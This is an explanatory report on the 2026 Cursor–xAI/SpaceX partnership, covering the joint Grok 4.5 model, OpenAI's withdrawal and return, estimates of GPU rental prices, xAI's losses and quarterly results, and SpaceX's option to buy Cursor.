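Cursor gave more detail in June at Compile, its first conference. The model had about 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition*. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, compared its size with that of Opus and GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI don't normally publish their models' sizes, so he was presumably relying on an estimate.

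The number of GPUs is consistent with the tenfold claim. In the rough estimate above, Composer 2.5 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, including Moonshot's share. Ten times as much computation would take 100,000 GPUs about eight weeks at the same speed, and less time on Blackwell chips.

Meanwhile, Musk was talking about Grok V9-Medium, which also had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. xAI had added data from Cursor to its training. According to Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, Musk announced that the model's main training was complete and that it would be released within weeks, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

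xAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on July 8. Neither had published its size at launch, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* pointed out, so its identity with the model from the conference is an inference. It is a strong one. The two 1.5-trillion-parameter models match each other, the timing fits Musk's forecast, and Cursor described Grok 4.5 as its first model trained with xAI. If the model Truell presented in June had been a different one, Cursor would have had two very large joint projects running at once and released only one of them under both companies' names.

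The companies' accounts of the hardware are harder to reconcile. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) quotes xAI's page, where xAI says it trained the model on "tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs", whereas the June figure was more than 100,000. xAI may have been counting GB300 modules instead of individual GPUs. Each module has two GPUs, so 50,000 modules would contain 100,000 GPUs. Or the figures may refer to different stages of training, since only the June figure was specifically about pretraining. Either way, the joint model used at least as many chips as Business Insider had reported for Composer 2.5, and quite possibly several times more.

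It is also unclear how much of the pretraining Cursor did. Cursor said in the forum that training began with a new pretrained model and continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Its engineers may have helped with the first stage, or they may have joined once xAI had a base model ready. Cursor's data recorded how programmers and AI agents work on code together, and xAI had little data of that kind. *Introducing Grok 4.5* says Cursor also mixed in research papers and problems from science and mathematics, because it wanted this model to do more than write software. Groups of AI agents built many of the practice problems for reinforcement learning, some of which would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

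By this stage the arrangement no longer much resembled a rental, because Cursor's data went into an xAI-branded model, trained on GPUs that xAI would have wanted for Grok anyway.

In a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal memo had described the model a little more cautiously, as competitive with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in some respects. It also reports that the companies had delayed the launch by a few days to make the model more efficient. Efficiency was the main selling point. According to figures collected by Handy AI, Grok 4.5 used 1.9 million tokens per task, against 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Anthropic's Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of the bug-fixing test, it needed less than a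 quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 did.

Cursor left CursorBench out of the Grok 4.5 results because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally been included in the training data. The model might have been trained on some of the answers, and Cursor could not tell how much that had helped. The results did include SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench, two tests that Cursor had also used for its Composer models.

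Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, four times the Composer 2.5 price for reading and 2.4 times for writing. Cursor kept both models, with Composer as the cheap one for everyday coding, and promised a new version of Composer. The companies released Grok 4.6 in August, two days before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Cursor expected the combined company's GPUs to make its models stronger and cheaper to run, but it gave no size or chip count for Grok 4.6 in its announcement.

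### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated August 28, proposed November 12 as the last day, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep the models it had, but it would get no new ones, including the upcoming Astra.

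OpenAI said it acted because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner, which explains why it acted so soon.

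IDC also saw a competitive motive. Its *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI had turned access to its models into a weapon that would strengthen Codex. Cursor had always faced this danger because it was a customer of its own competitors. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly, but that is less convenient than choosing a model from a menu, and some of them would probably have moved to Codex.

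OpenAI never carried out the plan. It extended the deadline when November 12 came, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and opens Astra to more developers and businesses. Constantin notes that it also includes stronger protections over how the models and their outputs are used.

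Those protections suggest that OpenAI's stated worry was at least partly genuine. AI companies usually forbid competitors from training models on their models' answers. Cursor is an unusually good place to collect such answers, because its records of programmers working with AI agents presumably include many sessions in which the agent ran on GPT or Claude. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of training on these answers, and nobody has shown that the Cursor data used to train Grok 4.5 contained any.

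Cursor could have coped with losing OpenAI's models much better in November than in April, because in November it had Composer for cheap everyday work, Grok for harder tasks and an owner with its own GPUs. Even so, SpaceX accepted new restrictions to keep OpenAI's models available, and Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family alongside Grok. Many customers evidently still want models that SpaceX does not make.

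## How much rent the GPUs could have earned

At April 2026 market prices, 50,000 of xAI's GPUs could have earned roughly $90 million to $180 million a month, depending mainly on whether the chips were older or newer. Nobody has published what Cursor paid. SpaceX wrote in its June prospectus's summary of the agreement that it would provide "certain GPU cluster compute capacity", but did not state the rent. Any figure is therefore an estimate based on a rough GPU count and the prices other customers were paying.

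### The calculation

A year has 8,760 hours, so an average month has 730.

monthly rent = number of GPUs × 730 × price per GPU-hour × share of hours paid for

The last term is 1 for a reserved cluster, because the customer pays for every hour. It is lower for on-demand GPUs. If customers rent them 60% of the time, the owner earns 60% of the full rent. The examples here use 1 because training on this scale practically requires a reservation.

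In a month, 50,000 GPUs supply 36.5 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the rent would be about $91 million a month, or $1.1 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of GPUs and prices, only as an illustration. The low price is typical of an H100 on a one-year contract in April 2026, the middle price is close to the late April price of the newer B200, and the high price is near the list price of a GB200 rented on demand.

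| GPUs | $2.50 an hour | $5 an hour | $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $37 million a month | $73 million a month | $146 million a month |
| 50,000 | $91 million a month | $183 million a month | $365 million a month |
| 90,000 | $164 million a month | $329 million a month | $657 million a month |

The largest figure is 18 times the smallest. Uncertainty about the number of GPUs contributes slightly more to that spread than uncertainty about the price, so the rent would still be uncertain even if the price leaked.

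Cursor may also have needed the GPUs for only a few weeks. By the rough estimate in the previous section, training Composer 2.5 took about 11 million GPU-hours, which would cost $28 million at $2.50 an hour, $55 million at $5 and $110 million at $10. Cursor probably did only part of that work on xAI's machines. If Cursor had rented the GPUs only to train Composer 2.5, xAI would more likely have earned a one-time sum in the tens of millions of dollars than a billion dollars a year.

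Cursor's income makes it hard to believe that it could have paid the larger rents for long. Its annual recurring revenue of $2 billion in February comes to about $167 million a month, and much of that went to Anthropic and OpenAI for their models. Renting 50,000 GPUs at $5 an hour each would have cost more than all of that revenue. Cursor could have paid for a month or two out of the $2 billion it was trying to raise, but hardly for a year.

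The larger model that Cursor and xAI trained together would have required far more GPU time. Composer 2.5 took the equivalent of about 13 million GPU-hours, counting both Moonshot's original training of Kimi and Cursor's own work. Ten times that is 130 million GPU-hours, worth $325 million at $2.50 an hour or $650 million at $5. But xAI got a new version of Grok from the joint work, so it may have charged Cursor for only part of it, or for none.

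### Market prices in spring 2026

Large GPU rentals are private deals, and the prices on cloud companies' websites are a poor guide to what they cost. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also studied Colossus II, surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers every month and publishes the range that covers the middle half of their prices. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February.

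The one-year price had risen almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis sells its price data and arranges some rentals, so it sees real transactions but also benefits from interest in the market.

SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that combines its survey with prices collected from cloud companies and marketplaces. That index barely moved over the same months, from $2.84 for an H100 in October to $2.80 in March. SemiAnalysis says this is because sellers often change their posted prices only after contract prices have moved. Someone who looked only at the composite index in April could easily have missed the shortage.

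Newer chips cost more, but the size of the difference varied by source. SemiAnalysis lists a composite price of $3.68 for a B200 in April. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, uses a daily index from the company Ornn to put the late April price at $4.95 on the spot market, where customers rent whatever is available at the current rate. In early March the spot price was only $2.31, about the same as an H100 on a one-year contract, even though a B200 is far more powerful. Such similar prices show that the market was not very efficient, and Tunguz called it opaque. Some sellers were still offering B200s for little more than the older H200, while others charged a large premium.

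List prices for the GB200, the chip that fills much of Colossus II, were higher still. The newsletter writer robonomics, in *SpaceX*, found that CoreWeave was asking $42 an hour for a machine with four GB200 GPUs, or $10.50 per GPU. Another company asked $9.08 an hour for a GB200 "superchip". robonomics counted that as one GPU, but a superchip normally contains two, which would make the price $4.54 per GPU, close to the B200's spot price.

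| Chip | Type of rental | Date | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| H200 | Spot | Late April 2026 | About $3.15 | Tunguz |
| B200 | Composite index | April 2026 | $3.68 | SemiAnalysis |
| B200 | Spot | Late April 2026 | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| GB200 | On demand, list price | June 2026 | $10.50 | robonomics |

### What sets the price

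Customers pay for the work a chip can do, so its generation matters most. If a newer chip counts as two H100s, as in the earlier estimate of xAI's fleet, it should rent for about twice as much. The late April prices fit this, since $4.95 is 2.1 times the middle of the H100 range. The kind of work also matters. SemiAnalysis found that H100s can still be the cheapest choice for training, while large mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest systems. Cursor needed to both train and run its model, because Composer is a mixture-of-experts model that has to attempt a huge number of coding problems during reinforcement learning.

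Longer contracts are usually cheaper per hour, because they spare the owner the risk of having empty machines or renting them out later at a lower price. H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand in January, the last month they were available that way, and $1.50 to $2.05 on a one-year contract. The difference was larger for newer chips. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) used $6.75 an hour for the first year of renting out a GB300 on one-year terms, and about $4.00 for a contract that fixed the price for six years. They expected one-year prices to fall as better chips arrived, so the owner in their model would not earn $6.75 for long.

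Many owners also wanted money in advance. SemiAnalysis' contract prices assume that the customer pays a quarter of the total up front, and by July some neoclouds were asking for all of it. A startup that pays early is in effect lending money to the GPUs' owner, so the GPUs cost it more than the hourly price.

Size and networking are harder to price. A GPU in a large cluster is worth more for training than the same GPU on its own, and the hourly rate often includes CPUs, storage and a fast network as well. SemiAnalysis describes clusters of about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s as typical of contracts that last four or five years. Cursor reportedly wanted a cluster of about that size, but probably for a much shorter time. Hardly anyone offered clusters that large on short contracts, so no index has a price for them. Neoclouds preferred long contracts partly because lenders would finance new GPUs only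 if a customer had made a long commitment. xAI's GPUs were already installed, so it could be more flexible, and a customer in a hurry might have paid extra for that.

Electricity has little direct effect on the price. Alderson calculated that using 300 megawatts all year at Tennessee's industrial rate of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost around $160 million, about 1% of what Anthropic later agreed to pay xAI each year. He counted only the first Colossus site. robonomics estimated 590 megawatts for everything Anthropic was renting, which raises the share to about 2%. Electricity for 50,000 of the newer GPUs would cost roughly $4 million a month, compared with $183 million in rent at $5 per GPU per hour.

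Prices were high in April mainly because there weren't enough GPUs. Customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some were renewing contracts for H100s at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, although such chips normally lose value quickly. SemiAnalysis reported people competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. AI agents that write code and image and video generators had greatly increased demand. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices and some data center operators delayed or abandoned their plans. Nishball and colleagues wrote that the supply of data centers had improved by early 2026 and that chip production had become the bottleneck, which made xAI's installed GPUs more valuable.

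xAI did have some weaknesses as a landlord. It was new to the business, and its own training had been very inefficient. If its network or mix of chips had reduced Cursor's MFU from 40% to 30%, each GPU-hour would have produced a quarter less training, and Cursor should have been willing to pay only three quarters as much. Even so, if Cursor used Colossus II, as Musk said it did for part of Composer 2.5, then $5 an hour is a better guess at the market price than $2.50. The lower price is for older chips and a longer commitment.

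### The Next Big Future estimate

The technology site Next Big Future published a much larger estimate on April 16, the day after the Business Insider report. According to a machine-written summary of the article, xAI could earn $280 million to $800 million a month from 200,000 GPUs at prices of $2.50 to $18 an hour. That income is inconsistent with those prices. In a month, 200,000 GPUs supply 146 million GPU-hours, which would bring in $365 million to $2.6 billion a month at the stated prices. The stated income implies an average price of $1.90 to $5.50 an hour.

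Unrented GPUs could explain the difference at the low end. If customers paid for 77% of the hours at $2.50 an hour, the income would be $280 million, and that share is plausible for a company just starting to rent out GPUs. At the high end, the same explanation would require customers to pay for only 30% of the hours at $18 an hour, and such a low share makes little sense in an optimistic case.

A mix of chips works better there. If about a fifth of the GPUs earned $18 an hour and the rest earned $2.50, the average would be $5.50 and the income about $800 million. The first Colossus site did have a minority of newer chips, about 30,000 GB200s. But $18 is more than even the desperate customers on Amazon's spot market were paying, and no large customer would have paid that for tens of thousands of GPUs. The original article may have allowed for discounts or subtracted some costs, or the summary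 may have combined numbers from separate calculations.

The monthly income is more believable than the hourly prices. It implies an average of $1.90 to $5.50 per GPU-hour, which is a sensible range for a mixed fleet in April. The low end is slightly below the one-year price of an H100, and the high end is slightly above the spot price of a B200.

The estimate is for renting out all 200,000 GPUs, which would have left none for Grok. Rent for Cursor's share would have been proportionally lower. At the same average prices, 50,000 GPUs would earn $70 million to $200 million a month, and 20,000 would earn $28 million to $80 million. The 200,000 was also an old count of one site. xAI had perhaps three times as many GPUs by then, so $800 million was, if anything, too low an estimate of what the entire fleet could earn.

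### Prices implied by the Anthropic and Google contracts

SpaceX signed two much larger customers and published what they would pay. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 GPUs, according to The Next Web's report on a regulatory filing. Dividing a monthly payment by the GPU-hours it covers gives the average price per GPU-hour.

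| Contract | Monthly payment | GPUs | Implied price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using the first announced number of GPUs | $1.25 billion | 220,000 | $7.78 |
| Anthropic, using the number in the June prospectus | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | $5.27 |
| Google | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.46 |

The $7.78 figure for Anthropic comes from *Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival* (Harmon, 2026), which called it about twice what Amazon charged for an H100 on demand. The article was written in late May, before SpaceX had disclosed how many GPUs the contract covered. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned over 220,000, but only at the first Colossus site. In the June 1 prospectus, the contract covers both sites and about 325,000 GPUs, a change that *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced through the two companies' documents. The $1.25 billion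 was the same in the May and June versions of the prospectus, so it most likely covered the larger number all along. That makes $5.27 the better figure, which is about a third more than Amazon's price. It applies only to the June terms, because Anthropic later agreed to pay more for additional capacity.

Google's price is still more than twice Anthropic's, and the most likely reason is that its chips are newer. SpaceX has not disclosed the types, but Alderson suspected that Google was getting GB200s while Anthropic had mostly H100s and H200s. robonomics guessed that Anthropic had rented the whole first site plus 95,000 GPUs at Colossus II, which would come to 200,000 older chips and 125,000 newer ones. If the older chips cost $2.40 an hour each, the middle of the April range, they would account for about $350 million of the monthly payment. The other $900 million would work out to nearly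 $10 an hour for each newer chip, not far below Google's $11.46. If the guess about the chips is right, the two customers may have paid similar prices for similar hardware.

Both would still have paid far more than the $6.75 that Nishball and colleagues used for a GB300 on a one-year contract in July. Some of the difference is because the payments also cover processors, storage and networking, and because both customers can leave at fairly short notice, which usually costs extra. Google also needed the GPUs quickly, and described them as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its business AI service.

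There are also reasons to doubt that this was an ordinary market price. Google reportedly owned about 6% of SpaceX and signed the contract a week before SpaceX was due to list on the stock market, when a large new source of income would help SpaceX's valuation. Alderson thought this probably played some part, but that the GPU shortage was also real. Anthropic's contract implied about $25 billion a year per gigawatt, and a reader of robonomics' article asked why CoreWeave earned less than $10 billion if GPUs were worth that much. The reader suggested that CoreWeave had locked in lower prices in earlier contracts, which is probably a large part of the answer.

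50,000 GPUs would earn about $192 million a month at Anthropic's average price and about $418 million at Google's. The first figure is close to the estimate based on April's spot prices. The second is probably too high for Cursor, which had much less money than Google and made its arrangement earlier, while prices were still rising.

According to robonomics, Reflection AI, an American startup that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300s from July. The report does not give the number of GPUs, but $150 million would rent about 30,000 at $6.75 an hour or 18,000 at Google's price. So by the summer at least one startup was willing to pay $150 million a month for what was probably a similar number of chips to Cursor's, though unlike Cursor it did not offer SpaceX coding data or a purchase option.

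## Whether the rent could offset xAI's losses

At April prices, rent on 50,000 GPUs would have covered between a tenth and a quarter of what xAI was losing in early 2026. By the third quarter, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, was almost certainly making an operating profit because of much larger customers, mainly Anthropic. But the segment was still spending far more on chips and buildings than it took in.

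### How much xAI was losing

SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.36 billion in 2025 and $2.47 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the June 3 version of its prospectus. These are operating losses, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, before interest and tax. They averaged about $823 million a month in the first quarter, up from $530 million a month in 2025.

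Some commentary in April assumed that xAI was losing $10 billion a year. That was much more than the 2025 loss but close to the more recent rate, since four quarters like the first quarter of 2026 would total $9.9 billion.

The segment also includes the social network X, so its loss isn't exactly xAI's, but most of it clearly came from xAI. In the first quarter, the segment had $818 million in revenue and spent $919 million on providing its services, sales and administration, so it nearly broke even before research and development. Research and development added $2.38 billion in costs, which SpaceX describes as mainly the training of Grok and work on other AI products. In 2023, when xAI had barely started, the segment made an operating profit of $39 million, not counting restructuring and a write-down of the Twitter brand, so X on its own was close to break-even. But X lost a lot of advertising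 in 2024, so it may have done worse since.

Research and development cost $1.47 billion more than in the first quarter of 2025. GPU depreciation, which spreads the price of the GPUs over the years a company uses them, accounted for $908 million of the increase. The GPUs that xAI could rent out were therefore the main reason its loss was growing.

Interest comes on top of the operating loss. In March, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used much of it to repay debts of xAI and X, including xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest. SpaceX as a whole had $664 million in interest expense in the first quarter, and some of that belongs to xAI.

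### The break-even calculation

At $2.50 an hour, roughly the April price of an older GPU on a one-year contract, 50,000 GPUs would earn $91 million a month, or 11% of the first-quarter loss. The table repeats the comparison at $5, a reasonable price for newer chips in April, and at $11.50, about what Google agreed to pay in June. It treats all of the rent as profit, so the GPU counts in the last column are minimums.

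| Price per GPU-hour | Monthly rent from 50,000 GPUs | Share of the monthly loss | GPUs needed to cover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $91 million | 11% | about 450,000 |
| $5 | $183 million | 22% | about 225,000 |
| $11.50 | $420 million | 51% | about 98,000 |

xAI had perhaps 610,000 GPUs at the time. At $2.50 an hour it would have had to rent out almost three quarters of them, which would have left little for Grok. At $5 it would have needed tenants for 37%, which was possible for a company with a lot of spare capacity. But Cursor, which reportedly wanted only tens of thousands, could not have been the only tenant.

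Another claim from April was that xAI could offset a $10 billion annual loss by renting out half of 200,000 GPUs. In a year, 100,000 GPUs supply 876 million GPU-hours, so the price would have to be:

$10 billion ÷ 876 million GPU-hours ≈ $11.40 per GPU-hour

That is more than four times what an H100 cost to rent in April, and most of those 200,000 GPUs were H100s and H200s. Renting out half of them would have earned $2.2 billion a year at $2.50 an hour, or $4.4 billion at $5. Covering even the smaller loss of 2025 would have required $7.25 an hour. Google later agreed to pay a similar price, though probably for newer chips, so the claim wasn't absurd. But for the GPUs it was about, it was too optimistic by a factor of two to five.

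All of this assumes that Cursor paid a market rent, but it may have paid no cash. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes the agreement as an exchange of computing power for data and intellectual property. In its prospectus, SpaceX warned that the compute agreement with Cursor might increase the AI segment's research and administrative expenses, and it discussed Cursor as a partner for improving Grok. If SpaceX had expected large rent payments, it would more naturally have mentioned them under revenue. SpaceX had also promised Cursor a payment as part of the option agreement, so it could have ended up paying Cursor more than it received.

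### Why rent is not profit

xAI would have had many of its costs with or without a tenant. The largest was depreciation. The AI segment recorded $1.49 billion of depreciation and amortization in the first quarter (amortization is the equivalent for things like brands and software), equal to 60% of its operating loss. A GPU depreciates on the same schedule whether xAI uses it, rents it out or leaves it idle. Much of the staff and the buildings would also cost the same. The reported loss already includes all of this, so subtracting it from the rent would count it twice when the question is how much the loss would shrink.

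A tenant adds other costs. Busy GPUs use more electricity than idle ones and probably need more repairs, and a paying customer expects engineers to be on call. The example below uses the earlier figure of $4 million a month for electricity and assumes that support and repairs cost another 5% of the rent, which is a guess. It also divides the segment's depreciation equally among the GPUs, at about $800 a month each. This is crude because newer chips cost more and the total includes some of X's assets.

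| 50,000 GPUs at $5 an hour | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Rent | $183 million |
| Electricity | −$4 million |
| Support and repairs | −$9 million |
| **Reduction in xAI's loss** | **$170 million** |
| Share of depreciation | −$41 million |
| **Profit after paying for the chips** | **$129 million** |

The first total applies to GPUs that xAI had already bought and wasn't using. The second is closer to what a rental business would earn if it had to pay for its own chips, but it is still too high because it leaves out the cost of buildings, most of the staff and interest.

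CoreWeave has to pay for all of those things out of its rent. In 2024 it kept about 64% of its roughly $1.9 billion in revenue before depreciation, interest, tax and stock-based pay. After depreciation and other running costs, its operating margin was 17%. Interest and other financing charges turned that profit into a net loss of $863 million. At a 17% margin, $183 million in rent would leave $31 million, or about 4% of xAI's monthly loss. CoreWeave's margin is a poor guide to what xAI could earn from idle chips in April 2026, but a better guide to what it could earn by buying more GPUs to rent out. GPU prices were higher in 2026 than when CoreWeave signed many of its contracts, so xAI might have done better.

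Renting could also slow xAI's own research. When the Anthropic deal became public in May, Peers pointed out that companies with leading models usually need all the computing power they can get. Any setback to Grok would come from renting out GPUs that xAI would otherwise have used for training, rather than GPUs that would have sat idle.

One way to value that training is by the cost of replacing the GPU. If xAI rented one out for $5 an hour and then had to rent a similar one elsewhere for $5, its loss would not shrink. This could have happened, since xAI was apparently still renting from other providers. SpaceX reported that the AI segment's research costs for cloud computing and data center infrastructure were $301 million higher in the first quarter than a year earlier.

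Subscriptions to Grok and X brought in $177 million more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $59 million more a month. The monthly rent on 50,000 GPUs would have been higher than that even at the lowest of the three prices, so renting was probably the better use of those chips in the short run. Over several years it might not be, because a Grok that programmers wanted to use could bring in far more than $59 million a month.

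### Covering the loss and paying for the chips

Even without an operating loss, xAI would have needed a lot of outside cash. Tunguz puts the AI segment's 2025 capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, at $12.7 billion. That was about 61% of the total for SpaceX's three segments. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $7.72 billion out of $10.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The operating loss includes only the depreciation on these purchases, which is much smaller at first than the cash xAI pays for them.

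SpaceX also publishes segment adjusted EBITDA, the operating result before depreciation, stock-based pay, restructuring and write-downs. Most of those items use little or no cash in the quarter, so the measure is a rough guide to the cash that the business earns or uses before it buys equipment. For the AI segment, it was −$609 million in the first quarter. Including capital spending, the segment needed about $8.3 billion in cash, or $2.8 billion a month. To cover that at $5 per GPU-hour, xAI would have had to rent out about 760,000 GPUs, more than it owned.

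The share of xAI's losses that the rent would offset depends on the measure of loss. Renting out 50,000 GPUs at $5 an hour would bring in $183 million a month, which would cover 90% of the adjusted EBITDA loss, 22% of the operating loss or 7% of the cash need. Calling the Cursor deal a route to break-even could therefore have been nearly right for adjusted EBITDA but far off for cash.

Morningstar noted that SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion during the first quarter. SpaceX put part of the difference into securities that it could sell again, and it held $7.8 billion of short-term securities at the end of March.

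Some analysts greatly understated what the chips cost. In its article on the Anthropic contract, Morningstar calculated that the rent would repay xAI's investment in 2.2 months even at double the disclosed cost. It apparently used SpaceX's figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, which covers construction of the data center but not the GPUs. Dividing the AI segment's capital spending by the capacity it added gives about $25 million per megawatt for 2025 and $39 million for early 2026, though these figures are imprecise because xAI pays for some equipment well before installing it. At those rates, the 590 megawatts that robonomics estimated for Anthropic would have cost $15 billion to $23 billion. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would repay that in 12 to 18 months, before any running costs, which is still very fast for a data center.

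### The results for the second and third quarters

| Quarter of 2026 | AI segment revenue | Revenue from renting compute | Operating result | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.82 billion | None known | −$2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second | $2.56 billion | $1.6 billion | −$1.26 billion | Most of SpaceX's $18.4 billion |
| Third | $7.56 billion | About $6 billion (estimate) | $0.3 billion to $1 billion (estimate) | $16.4 billion |

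Cloud services agreements that SpaceX had signed since April brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, or 63% of the segment's revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The operating loss fell by about half. Revenue rose by $1.74 billion from the first quarter and costs by about $530 million, so xAI kept roughly 70 cents of each additional dollar. Adjusted EBITDA rose from −$609 million to +$1.15 billion, so the segment was already past break-even by this measure.

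Nearly all of the rent seems to have come from one customer. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from a buyer the company called only "Customer B", and that the figure suggests this was Anthropic. That is about $1.52 billion of the $7.8 billion total. If Customer B was Anthropic and all of its payments were rent, about $80 million of the $1.6 billion in rent came from anyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the remainder could be anywhere from about $20 million to $140 million.

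This puts a rough limit on what Cursor paid. Renting 50,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour from April 21 to the end of June would have cost more than $200 million, so Cursor probably rented far fewer GPUs, used them only briefly or paid mostly in something other than cash. SpaceX might also have recorded money from Cursor under another heading, but the amount would have been limited, because the AI segment's other revenue grew by only about $140 million from the first quarter, and Grok and X subscriptions were growing too.

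In the third quarter, revenue almost tripled to $7.56 billion, and SpaceX as a whole reported an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). By then SpaceX had renamed the AI segment "Super Intelligence".

The company-wide figures allow an estimate of the AI segment's result. Connectivity, which is mostly the satellite internet service Starlink, earned $2.37 billion of the operating profit. That leaves about $420 million for the AI and Space segments together. Space had lost $662 million in the first quarter and a little over $500 million in the second. If Space lost money again, the AI segment earned more than $420 million, perhaps close to $1 billion if the loss was as large as before.

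The segment's costs suggest a slightly lower profit. They rose by $4.6 billion from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment spent an average of about $2.6 billion a quarter over the last nine months of 2025, and adding the increase gives costs of around $7.2 billion and a profit of roughly $300 million. Neither method is exact, but a loss would require an unusually good quarter for the rocket business.

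Rent also has to be estimated for the third quarter. EconoTimes reports $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines rent with subscriptions, data licensing and sales of access to Grok. This category has probably also included Cursor's revenue since August 14, when SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. If the older subscriptions and services brought in about $500 million, similar to the second quarter, and Cursor brought in $300 million to $500 million in its first seven weeks as part of SpaceX, rent would have been about $6 billion, or 80% of the segment's revenue.

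Anthropic probably paid most of it. Its original contract alone was worth $3.75 billion a quarter, and it had since agreed to pay for more capacity. Gerut also lists Google among the companies leasing computing power from SpaceX, but Measured AI notes that Google's payments were not due to begin until October, so they can't explain much of the third-quarter result.

The forecast that renting out GPUs could bring xAI to break-even came true within about six months, in terms of operating result. Anthropic was the decisive tenant, with several times as many GPUs as Cursor had reportedly wanted. Cursor also helped in the third quarter, but as a subsidiary with its own paying customers. Any rent it owed xAI after August 14 would have moved money within SpaceX and added nothing to the group's revenue.

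The cash forecast looks much worse. According to The Information, SpaceX used up $16 billion in cash in the second quarter, mostly because of its AI data centers, while its revenue was $7.8 billion. In the third quarter, the AI segment's capital spending was $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue. Even if all that revenue had been profit, it would have fallen almost $9 billion short of covering the spending.

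Investors and lenders made up the difference. In its June listing, SpaceX planned to sell 556 million shares at $135 each, which would raise about $75 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had cash reserves of around $100 billion by August, and that it raised another $25 billion by selling bonds. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that it still had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, not counting securities. That was twice as much as at the end of 2025.

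That spending will also raise the segment's costs later. If xAI depreciates $16.4 billion of equipment over five years, one quarter's purchases will add about $800 million to its quarterly costs once the equipment is running. That could be as much as the segment's third-quarter profit. Google's rent of $2.76 billion a quarter would cover the depreciation on about three such quarters of spending, before counting electricity and staff.

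## How the GPU supply became part of an option to buy Cursor

SpaceX and Cursor signed their agreement on the GPUs on April 19, 2026, the same day that Cursor gave SpaceX the option to buy it for $60 billion. Under the terms that SpaceX published, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion if it decided not to buy. SpaceX did buy Cursor, so it never had to pay the $10 billion, and Cursor's owners received SpaceX shares. No charge to Cursor for the GPUs is publicly known.

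### The April 21 announcement

SpaceX announced in a post on X that it was working with Cursor on AI for coding and "knowledge work", and that later in the year it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work. Associated Press' *SpaceX says it can buy AI coding tool Cursor for $60B* (2026) points out that Cursor's own statement about training on Colossus did not mention the possible sale.

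SpaceX published its post just before the New York Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $50 billion. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*, the Times then changed its story to describe an option. Nobody has explained the $50 billion figure. It could have been the purchase price minus the $10 billion, or a mix-up with the valuation in Cursor's funding round.

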